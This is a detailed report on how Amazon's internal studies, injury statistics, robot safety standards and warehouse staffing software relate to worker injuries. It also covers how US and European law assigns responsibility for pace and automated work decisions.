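Amazon's analysts have studied the pace of work with data that no outsider has. Some of their work became public through *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee under its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed workers who had come forward, who may have had worse experiences than most. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training material for first-aid staff. The internal studies are stronger evidence than the interviews because Amazon commissioned them for its own use, but the committee saw only some of them.

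Project Soteria began in 2020, after injury rates in Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates, paused discipline for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. To find out which changes had helped, Soteria's analysts examined 42 variables, using more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks.

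The number of orders, the number of items each worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted had the strongest links to injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for speed, which the analysts attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. They estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. Workers also had more idle time when nobody monitored their rates, and the analysts thought these pauses broke up long periods of fast work.

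The figure for warnings is the hardest to interpret because a worker whose back already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and then report an injury that the warning did not cause. The pandemic also changed many things at once. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that Soteria had not accounted for such confounding factors.

Soteria recommended that Amazon keep the pause on speed-related discipline and test more generous time off. Senior leaders rejected both ideas and asked for ways to reduce injuries without lowering productivity. The analysts then proposed sending automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon adopted the 3% threshold when it resumed discipline in October 2020, but later went back to 5%.

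Soteria's next analysis estimated the fastest pace that would keep the likelihood of injury below a set level. It concluded that pickers at robotic sites could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, provided Amazon made other changes. These included full staffing, over 600% more unpaid time off and many more warnings, though the same report had linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

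The choice of target can leave workers no safer. The analysis treated the existing level of injuries as acceptable and used the benefit of better staffing and more rest to raise output. If the aim had been to minimise injuries at 282 items an hour, the same changes could have made the work safer.

### Two pilots and a counter-study

Soteria also tested job rotation at a warehouse in Washington state between April and June 2021. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by half among pickers who spent at least a quarter of their shift on another task. The average pick rate first dropped from 300 to 260 an hour, then rose above 300. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one building over a few months, and the committee's account does not give the number of injuries. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee could not establish whether that practice came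 from this pilot.

Another proposal, from Soteria's analysts, would have slowed the pace that robots set by leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before a new shelf arrived at a station. Suppose a picker handles 282 items an hour and takes two from each shelf, so a new shelf arrives about every 26 seconds. Adding 10 seconds before every shelf would cut her rate to about 203 items an hour, a loss of more than a quarter. Amazon could have limited the loss by using the gap less often.

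Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant evidence that speed caused injuries. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some people were both slower and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty".

Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time. Suppose ten pickers strain their backs after months of picking 250 items an hour, and each slows to 100 on the day she reports the injury. The data would link all ten injuries to slow work, even if the fast work had caused them. Core AI also had no data on the rates Amazon expected, so it could not tell whether demanding targets made people rush. Another internal analysis, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, did find a strong correlation between injuries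 and productivity at robotic sites. An Amazon witness criticised that analysis for leaving out factors such as how long people had worked there.

Amazon followed Core AI's advice and dropped the pilot of longer gaps. Instead, it tried holding short safety meetings every two weeks rather than every four for workers in their first six months, and concluded that the more frequent meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders. Neither Soteria nor Core AI settled whether slowing the shelves would prevent injuries. Amazon could have found out by lengthening the gap at randomly chosen stations.

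### Project Elderwand

Around 2021, analysts on Project Elderwand studied pickers at robotic sites to find how many items a person could pick in a shift before the strain on the lower back became excessive. They proposed a limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour over the nine hours left after two half-hour breaks. The average picker handled 2,398 items a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Several workers told the committee that managers expected 350 an hour.

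Elderwand estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. The limit would also cut the average picker's items by 19.1% (458 ÷ 2,398), so the analysts seem to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to repetition. Elsewhere, they calculated that each additional 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 items would cut injury risk by only about 3 to 4%. The project is good evidence that pickers exceeded a recommended level of strain, but much weaker evidence of how many injuries a limit would prevent.

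The analysts proposed enforcing the limit with software that would track each worker's pace and stop sending her tasks when she needed a break. This would protect the worker, since neither she nor her manager could keep the station running to meet a target.

Amazon approved only a preliminary test, mainly to measure the effect on operations. The analysts had warned that it would be too small to measure any reduction in injuries. Amazon's lawyers later told the committee that the software had not worked, and a company witness explained that it could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. This fault in the software did not show that the limit itself was wrong. Amazon says it chose other ways to reduce physical strain. It kept a programme that offers workers a 30-second pause every hour to stretch or breathe, although, according to an internal document, the programme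 had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

Soteria estimated that people could work at up to 341 items an hour without raising the existing number of injuries. Elderwand's figure of 216 was based instead on a recommended limit on back strain, which the existing pace already exceeded.

Amazon's spokeswoman said the Senate report relied on outdated documents and that conditions had since improved, according to Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*. She also said a Washington state judge had rejected allegations that Amazon required people to work unsafely. The studies are old, but Amazon has not published newer ones that would show whether the relationship between pace and injury has changed.

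### Amazon's injury rates since the studies

US employers must report workplace injuries at larger warehouses to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) used these reports to calculate injury rates per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites. In the table, lost-time injuries make a person miss work, and light-duty injuries keep her from her regular tasks.

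| Year | Lost time | Light duty | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

Lost-time injuries fell by more than half in four years, while light-duty injuries rose by about a third. Robotic warehouses in the earlier study showed a similar pattern. More robots might explain the trend, but so might a policy of giving injured people light work instead of sending them home.

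The table also helps explain why the two sides describe the same company so differently. Amazon emphasises lost time and measures progress from 2019. The coalition counts injuries that lead to light duty as serious and measures from 2020, the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate. Pandemic measures had reduced injuries that year, and the total fell by only about 10% from that level.

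The choice of measure also affects the coalition's comparison of Amazon's general warehouses with other companies' in 2024. Amazon had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.0 at the other companies. Light-duty cases account for the whole gap, since Amazon's lost-time rate, about 1.0, was lower than the other companies' rate. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that employ more than 1,000 people. The coalition objects that Amazon makes up 79% of employment in that group, so the company is largely comparing itself with its own average.

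Amazon reported that its recordable rate in US warehousing fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years. Its lost-time rate there fell 79% over six years but did not change in the last year. If the 16% fall applied to the coalition's 2024 total rate of 6.2 for Amazon's general warehouses, the 2025 rate would be about 5.2, still above other companies' 2024 rate of 3.7. Amazon's figures do not separate robotic sites from conventional ones.

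All these rates depend on which injuries Amazon records. The Senate committee alleged that Amazon's first-aid staff sometimes delayed sending people to outside doctors, which could keep an injury off the record. Amazon denies under-reporting and told the Associated Press that a six-month federal investigation had found no intentional or systematic errors, according to OHS Canada's *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024).

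### Collisions, punctures and fires

A robot can hurt someone by driving into her, dropping its load or damaging something dangerous. *As Robots Take Over Warehousing, Workers Pushed to Adapt* (O'Brien, 2019) reported workers' unease about working near half-ton machines that direct themselves. In December 2018, 24 workers from an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, went to hospital after fumes escaped from a can of bear repellent. Local officials said an automated machine had punctured it. Better routing would not have prevented the puncture if the can was already in the machine's way.

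Ocado's robots have been involved in two large fires. In February 2019, according to the company, an electrical fault in a charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot in Andover, southern England. The fire destroyed the warehouse. In July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire that damaged a small part of the building. Nobody died in either fire.

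The two cases involve different failures. A routing model could not have prevented the fault in the charger. A collision can result from a routing error, but also from a worn wheel or a positioning error. A small fire among a grid's densely packed plastic crates may be hard to reach and has plenty of fuel, and stopping the robots does not put it out. Fire detection, sprinklers and evacuation therefore have to work independently of the coordination software.

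These accidents show that physical failures can injure people and destroy buildings, but not how often a robot hits a worker. Two fires at one company are also too few to estimate the risk elsewhere.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the learned model

The oldest safeguard is an exclusion zone, a fenced area where robots run and people normally do not enter. If the coordination software sends every robot to the wrong place, the fence still separates them from people. This is one reason a poor traffic forecast usually reduces throughput without endangering workers.

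People still have to enter the robot area to recover fallen goods and repair robots. In a common industrial design, a worker requests access at a gate, and a safety controller stops the robots in that section before the gate unlocks. Each person who enters takes a key from the control panel and carries it inside. The robots cannot restart until everyone has left and returned their keys, and a worker has reset the system from a place where they can see that the area is empty. Amazon's vest stops robots that come too close, so part of the floor can keep running while someone is inside.

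Robots that share space with people also need protective stops, in which a safety sensor halts the machine automatically when someone enters a defined field around it. The sensor, often a laser scanner, acts on the brakes through its own controller. The planning software may want the robot to continue, but it cannot cancel the stop. The field must be longer than the distance the robot needs to halt:

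stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 1.2 metres and 1.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect her at least 3.3 metres away. If a heavy cart halves the braking rate, this distance rises to about 5.6 metres. Engineers can extend the scanner's detection field for heavy loads or make the robot drive more slowly.

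The main international standard for driverless industrial trucks and the areas where they operate is ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023. It requires the system that detects people to reach "performance level d", a grade of reliability from another standard, ISO 13849-1. At this level, the safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm.

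That is a demanding requirement for one robot, but a fleet accumulates hours quickly. If the 200 Proteus robots at Tracy each ran for 6,000 hours a year, they would total 1.2 million hours. At the limit of the standard, the fleet could have about one dangerous failure a year. The failure would hurt someone only if a person was in the robot's path before anyone noticed the fault. Fences prevent this by keeping people away from the robots. Infobae says Proteus can move freely near people because of its sensors, so the change from fenced robots to robots like Proteus makes the reliability of those sensors more important.

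Protective stops can also create work. An unnecessary stop may hold up other robots, and a manager under pressure might want to shorten the protective fields or rush the access procedure. The company should therefore not let anyone whose appraisal depends on throughput change these settings.

None of this protects a picker from back injuries. A protective stop halts a robot that is about to hit her, but no comparable device halts a station that has brought her too many items. A counter could have enforced Elderwand's limit in this way by pausing the station at 1,940 items, however many orders were waiting.

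### Catching up after a stoppage

A stoppage can injure people after the robots have started moving again, because workers have to rush to catch up. Suppose a picker normally handles 266 items an hour and has to pick 798 before a truck leaves in three hours. If a deadlock stops her station for 30 minutes, she has to pick 319 an hour to finish on time, 20% faster than usual. An hourly limit would protect her, but a limit on items per shift would not, because her total for the shift does not change.

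She may have rested during those 30 minutes, which could offset some of the strain, unless her manager sent her to another station. People in a hurry may also lift badly, leave packages on the floor or step into the robots' area before it is safe. No published study appears to have measured injuries in the hours after a robot stoppage.

The closest evidence comes from sales events, when orders rise sharply and deadlines stay tight. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of Prime Day 2024, about a third more than the 770 in the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday. These counts don't adjust for the extra hours Amazon's staff work in such weeks. If they worked 20% more hours during Prime Day week, 924 injuries would be expected at the previous week's rate, and the increase in injuries per hour worked would be about 12%.

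Injury rates correct for this. The committee's interim report of July 2024 used Amazon's internal data from 2019 and 2020 and found that weekly injury rates were highest in the busiest shopping periods. The Strategic Organizing Center notes that internal documents showed Amazon had filled only 71% of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021. So the danger in busy weeks may come from long hours, understaffing and inexperience as well as speed. Some of these conditions also follow a stoppage, but an afternoon's backlog may do less harm than a week of overtime.

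A company could reduce the risk by deciding in advance which orders may miss their truck. Without such a rule, the people at the stations have to make up the lost time. Coordination software could apply the rule by spreading the backlog over several shifts or sending some orders to another building.

### Too few people, or the wrong person

Staffing software can harm workers by leaving an area short of people. If it moves five of 20 packers elsewhere just before a delayed truck arrives, each of the other 15 would have to pack a third more to keep up. The software can also send someone to a task they aren't trained for, or back to work that injured them before. Soteria found that previously injured people were more likely to be injured again.

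Moving people between areas may also hide how much strain they are under. Suppose a picker handles 1,200 items in one area before lunch and 1,200 in another after it. She has exceeded Elderwand's limit of 1,940, but each area's record shows only 1,200. Software that counts only the number of people in each area would miss this. To catch it, the software would have to keep a running total for each person, which requires the kind of individual tracking that many workers object to. For old injuries, the software might need only a note that someone should not reach above her shoulders, with no medical details.

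Reassignment can also protect people, as it seems to have done in Soteria's rotation pilot. The benefit probably depends on whether the new task uses different muscles. A program that moves people only to fill gaps will sometimes give them a useful change by chance, but it may also move a tired picker to another picking station.

Soteria's analysts suspected that idle minutes helped to prevent injuries in 2020, though they did not test this separately. Amazon's load-balancing software could remove those minutes, so Amazon has a reason to check injuries before it expands the software.

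Nobody has published a comparison of injuries with and without automatic staffing moves, so all of this is inferred from related evidence. Burtch and colleagues studied robots, and Soteria studied pace, discipline and rest.

### Near misses, pace and reassignments

A near miss, such as a robot stopping just short of a person, can reveal a danger before it appears in injury records. Amazon says more than 200,000 employees used its reporting tool, Dragonfly, to submit safety suggestions in 2025, and that it carried out 10.4 million inspections. It has not published how many reports concerned robots. Robot logs could help, because they record protective stops even if nobody reports them. The number of stops caused by people per 1,000 hours of robot operation would show whether close encounters were becoming more common.

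Data on pace are just as scarce. Amazon says it does not use fixed quotas. But one worker wrote in complaints to New York's labour department that supervisors asked for 150 items an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal", Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse*. Published figures for items per hour at each type of station, for the fastest tenth of workers as well as the average, would help to resolve such disputes. The figures should also include how often shelves arrive.

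A useful record of each reassignment would include its time, the worker's tasks before and after it, and whether the software or a manager chose it. OSHA already publishes the date and time of individual injuries at larger sites. Amazon could match these with its staffing logs and check whether injuries are more common in the hour after a reassignment.

A single building has too few injuries for this test. At six injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, a site with 1,000 such workers has about 60 a year. If 5% of working hours fall within an hour of a move, we would expect about three injuries in those hours even if moves had no effect, and a rise to six could easily be chance. Across 50 similar sites the expected number is 150, and a doubling to 300 could not plausibly be chance. Outside researchers can get the injury dates but not the staffing logs, so only Amazon can currently run the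 test.

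## Who answers for a decision in law

Suppose staffing software moves a packer to a picking station at two o'clock. The robots there bring shelves fast enough for her to handle 300 items an hour, compared with 200 in packing. Her manager sees the move on his screen and could cancel it, but he is dealing with a jam and lets it stand. Two hours later she strains her shoulder.

The company had the legal duty to keep her safe. Several people could have prevented the move, including the engineers who set the software's goals, the executives who wanted fewer overrides, and the manager. The company also holds almost all the records that could show why the software selected her.

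### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on people who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. They absorb the blame, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

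The manager fits this description well. The log will show that the software proposed a move at two and that he could have cancelled it but did not. It will probably not show that a new plan arrives every three minutes, or that his own boss wants fewer manual changes. The worker could be in the same position if the company decides that she lifted badly.

The idea fits legal liability less well. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 puts the duty on employers, so OSHA fines the company, not the shift manager. A company can try to defend itself by blaming an employee's misconduct, but it must show that it had a rule against the conduct, taught employees the rule, checked for violations and enforced the rule. A company that discouraged overrides would struggle to show this. A supervisor's knowledge usually counts as the company's, so proof that the manager saw the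 danger could strengthen the case against the company.

Workers' compensation, the insurance most American employers must carry, does not depend on blaming him either. It pays for treatment and part of the lost wages whoever was at fault. In return, the injured worker usually cannot sue her employer. She might be able to sue an outside supplier of the software, but Amazon writes much of its own.

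In the European Union, a 1989 directive makes the employer responsible for health and safety in every aspect of the work, and workers' own obligations do not reduce that responsibility. So a manager is more likely to take the blame inside the company, where he could lose a bonus or his job over an injury for which no regulator would fine him.

### Proving that a pace is dangerous

The broadest American safety rule, the general duty clause, requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To use it against the picking station, OSHA would have to prove that the pace was a hazard, that the company or its industry recognised it, that serious harm was likely, and that a feasible remedy existed. Amazon's internal studies linking pace to injuries could help OSHA prove that the company recognised the hazard, while another internal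 study that disputed those findings could help the defence.

No federal standard sets a safe pace. OSHA issued an ergonomics standard in 2000, but Congress repealed it a few months later. OSHA has still used the general duty clause against Amazon over lifting and awkward postures. The two sides settled those cases in December 2024, and Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures across the company. The measures may matter more than the payment, which is tiny for a company of Amazon's size.

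### European rules on decisions about individuals

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The employment category includes software that monitors and evaluates workers, and software that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Whether the category covers the two o'clock move depends on how the software chose the packer. It applies if the software picked her because she works fast, but may not if the software took the first five people on a list.

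The odd result is that a company may avoid the high-risk duties if its software treats workers as interchangeable, but takes them on if it adds data on each person's abilities to make assignments safer.

Where the category applies, the supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, and override or stop it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much time they need. The packer's manager had the authority, but a regulator could reasonably find that he lacked the support. The employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system, though it does not need their agreement.

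None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the employment category and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as for decisions necessary to a contract. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and actually considers it.

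To stay outside Article 22, the company would argue that the manager genuinely controlled the move, but that makes the move its own supervisor's choice. If it argues instead that he had no time to look, the decision starts to seem fully automated.

The worker would also have to show that the move affected her significantly. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam accepted that Uber's automated allocation of rides, on which drivers' income depended, had such an effect. An hourly-paid picker earns the same at either station, so a single afternoon's move is a weaker case. An injury or a pattern of such moves would strengthen it.

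### Amazon's fine in France

The best-known European case on warehouse software concerned the data behind such decisions. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million, mainly over data from workers' hand scanners. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three indicators that the authority considered illegal:

- "Stow Machine Gun" recorded an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
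- "Idle time" recorded when a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The authority objected that workers might have to justify every short pause, and that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days. It did not object to moving workers in real time. It reasoned that supervisors could do this with live data, and that weekly totals would be enough for planning and appraisals.

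Amazon responded by switching off the first indicator and raising the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. It also appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025.

The court found all three indicators lawful. They did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health and safety, according to *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a summary by ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts. The court seems to have read the indicators more narrowly than the CNIL did. The latency indicator covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse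 monitoring*. The court also noted that the 1.25-second rule did not require anyone to work faster.

Amazon lost on the 31-day retention period because it could not show why each purpose required keeping all the indicators that long. The ruling limits how much detail a warehouse may store about its workers, but still allows it to measure ten-minute pauses and to move workers based on live data.

### Quota laws in California and New York

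Some American states regulate pace more directly. California's warehouse quota law, in effect since 2022, defines a quota as a required speed or number of tasks in a set time, with possible discipline for anyone who falls short. SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* explains that employers must give workers written notice of each quota, including the number of tasks per hour and any discipline they could face for missing it. Employers may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet, or that conflicts with safety law.

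In May 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give this notice at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. The penalties of $4.7 million and $1.2 million came to about $2,000 for each of the nearly 3,000 workers involved. The Washington Post called the total the largest fine under the law so far.

Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas and judges people over a long period against the performance of their whole site. The commissioner replied that comparing workers with one another was "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* (2024). If a target that moves with the site's average does not count as a quota, any company can keep the pressure on workers and avoid the law by not setting a fixed number.

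New York's law, in force since June 2023, has the same weakness. It protects only warehouse employees who are subject to a quota, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 780. Definitions*. Employers that neither set quotas nor monitor speed do not have to start doing either, according to *Weakened Warehouse Worker Protection Act Still Packs Punch* (2023) by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The section that forbids harmful quotas, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 782*, mentions meals, rest and toilets but not injuries.

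New York has since added a separate duty to reduce injuries, which does not depend on a quota. Since June 2025, employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across the state, have had to run a programme to reduce musculoskeletal disorders, according to Mondaq's *New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act Goes Into Effect June 1, 2025*. They must evaluate each job in writing for risk factors such as a rapid pace and repetitive motion.

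On 3 November 2026 the state's labour department wrote that it had opened an investigation into Amazon's compliance at JFK8, a warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 workers. Irizarry Aponte reports that workers there allege in their complaints that Amazon has not produced the job evaluations or put quotas in writing, and that managers refused to discuss a safety plan the staff had drawn up. Amazon says it complies with the law. The department has not announced any findings.

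### California's law on dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews, and the employer may not use a result that person cannot corroborate. The employer must give the employee a written notice, and she can ask for a description of her own data.

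The law does not define "primarily", which is likely to lead to litigation, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). Under the law, once a plaintiff shows that the employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The new law does little for the packer, because moving her was neither discipline nor dismissal. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law would protect her if the company later dismissed her because a program scored her as too slow. It could also protect the manager if a program that counts ignored warnings led to his dismissal.

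One provision covers every kind of decision and bars employers from using an automated decision system to violate health and safety law. A program that recommends moving a worker fits the definition of such a system fairly well, because its recommendation assists or replaces a person's judgement and has a material effect on people. But somebody must first prove the safety violation, and it is difficult to prove that a pace of work is dangerous. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

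Workers cannot easily bring such a case themselves. Earlier versions of the bill let them sue for damages, but the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed that right. The final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

### Robot routes and stock levels

Software can also make a worker's job faster or heavier without making any decision about her. Suppose nobody had moved the packer because she was already a picker, and new routing software began to bring her a shelf every 20 seconds instead of every 26. Or suppose the stock software ordered three times as much bottled water before a hot weekend, and she spent the day lifting it.

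The table sets out how far each rule reaches. It assumes that the company is large enough for the rule to apply.

| Rule | Moving a worker | Robot routes and stock levels |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment category (from December 2027) | Yes, if the software chose her by her behaviour or traits | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if nobody really reviewed the move and it affected her significantly | Almost certainly not |
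| SB 947, human review (from July 2027) | No, unless it counts as discipline | No |
| SB 947, ban on breaking safety law | Probably | Doubtful |
| State quota laws | Only if she has a quota at the new station | Only if she can be disciplined for falling behind |
| New York's injury-reduction duty | Yes, through the evaluation of each job | Yes, where they change the pace or strain of a job |
| EU machinery rules | No | Yes for the design of robots and stations, not for stock |
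| General safety law, US and EU | Yes, if someone can prove the danger | Yes, on the same condition |

The newer laws on algorithms do have this gap, because they start from a decision about a person. Older safety law addresses the problem more directly. The EU's 1989 directive requires employers to adapt work to the individual, in particular to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". This applies whether a conveyor belt, a manager or a neural network sets the rate.

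European machinery law similarly requires designers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles such as "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". This requirement appears in the Machinery Directive of 2006, and the Machinery Regulation that replaces it on 20 January 2027 keeps it. A station where shelves arrive every few seconds clearly has a machine-determined work rate.

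But the passage does not forbid such a station or set a maximum speed. The duty also falls on the manufacturer at the design stage. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as their manufacturer, so Amazon could not shift the duty to a supplier. Under the new Regulation, anyone who later changes the software can become responsible as a manufacturer, but only if the change creates a danger that requires certain kinds of new protective measures. An update that only makes the robots bring shelves sooner would probably not qualify.

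The Regulation also requires self-driving robots to have a supervisory function that gives a person an accurate view of their movements, alerts her to danger and lets her stop them remotely. This function will help her prevent collisions, but it will not warn her that a picker's station is running too fast.

The law covers a pace that robots set, but mostly through general duties that a regulator has to apply one building at a time. New York's requirement for written evaluations is the most practical of these rules, because the employer has to examine the pace before anyone is hurt.

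### Who can obtain the records

To prove that the move contributed to her injury, the packer would need at least three records: the time of the move, her speed before and after it, and the reason the software chose her. How many of these she can get depends on where she works.

The New York State Senate's *Section 785 Right to request* lets current employees ask for a description of each quota that applies to them. If they believe a quota led to discipline or cost them a break, they can also ask for 90 days of their own speed data and combined data for similar workers. An injury is not grounds for requesting this data. The employer has 14 days to respond, but an employee who gets no answer cannot sue, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect* (2023). If Amazon is right that it has no quotas, its employees may have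 no rights under this section.

SB 947 gives her a description of her data only after she is disciplined or dismissed. Federal rules let her see the company's injury log, which will record her shoulder injury but not the staffing plan. OSHA can demand the staffing records in an investigation if it knows they exist and matter.

In Europe, she can ask the company for a copy of her personal data under the GDPR, and it must normally reply within a month. The copy should include her scans and her reassignment, but not the robots' routes. Privacy law also works against her. If her pain develops over three months, a company that follows the French ruling may have deleted the detailed scans by then and kept only weekly totals, which would hide a sudden change at two o'clock. The AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless another law sets a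 different period. A company could protect privacy and preserve evidence by keeping detailed data only for the hours around a reassignment or a reported injury, and restricting who may see it.

### Bargaining over the software

Regulators usually arrive after an injury, but a works council or a union can try to set limits before the software starts. Employees elect a works council to represent them inside a company. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement for some decisions, including the introduction of technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

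Staffing software that uses scanner data clearly falls under this rule. Software that only tracks robots may not. But the council also has a say in how the employer carries out general health duties, which could include how often shelves arrive. The council has less power over single transfers. It can normally object only if a transfer will last more than a month or greatly changes the conditions of work, so it could not stop the two o'clock move. It could, however, negotiate a general limit on such moves in advance.

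The data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop collecting minute-by-minute performance data at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. In February 2023 the administrative court in Hannover overturned the order, accepting that Amazon needed the data to run the building, including to move workers at short notice when the flow of goods changed. This was a first-instance decision, but the Conseil d'État later took a similar view of Amazon's indicators in France. If data protection law permits this kind of monitoring, workers who want stricter limits have to negotiate them.

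French companies must consult their works councils before introducing new technology, but they do not need the councils' consent. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's pilot of AI tools because the consultation had not finished. The ruling suggests that a French employer could not avoid consultation by calling its staffing software a pilot, although the case did not concern a warehouse.

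American workers can bargain over such software only through a union, and Amazon has resisted that. JFK8's workers voted for a union in 2022, and in 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency for union disputes, ordered Amazon to bargain with them, according to the Teamsters (2026), the union they have joined. In June, one of the agency's judges issued a second order, covering a delivery centre in San Francisco, according to *NLRB Judge Hits Amazon With Bargaining Order At SF Facility* (Campbell, 2026), though the Teamsters described it as a ruling by the board itself. The article adds that the board's Republican majority may use the case to reconsider when it can order a company to bargain.

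Progress towards a contract has also been slow at Canada's only unionised Amazon warehouse, near Vancouver. Its roughly 800 workers want the contract to cover workload and safety, among other things. They still had none in February 2026, seven months after the union won recognition, according to Unifor (2026), which represents them.

California's new law, SB 947, gives companies a reason to negotiate, because a collective agreement can waive it. The agreement must do so explicitly, and the waiver is valid only if the agreement also sets pay and working conditions and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define that protection, so a union could ask for a right to refuse a station that strains an old injury, or a promise not to discipline managers who override the software for safety reasons. A weak union might agree to the waiver in return for something less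 useful.

Federal labour law also requires an employer to give a recognised union, but not an injured worker, information relevant to bargaining or to a grievance. The union at JFK8 could ask for the logs of staffing moves and compare them with injury dates. It would first need a bargaining order that Amazon obeys, and Amazon could still contest the request.
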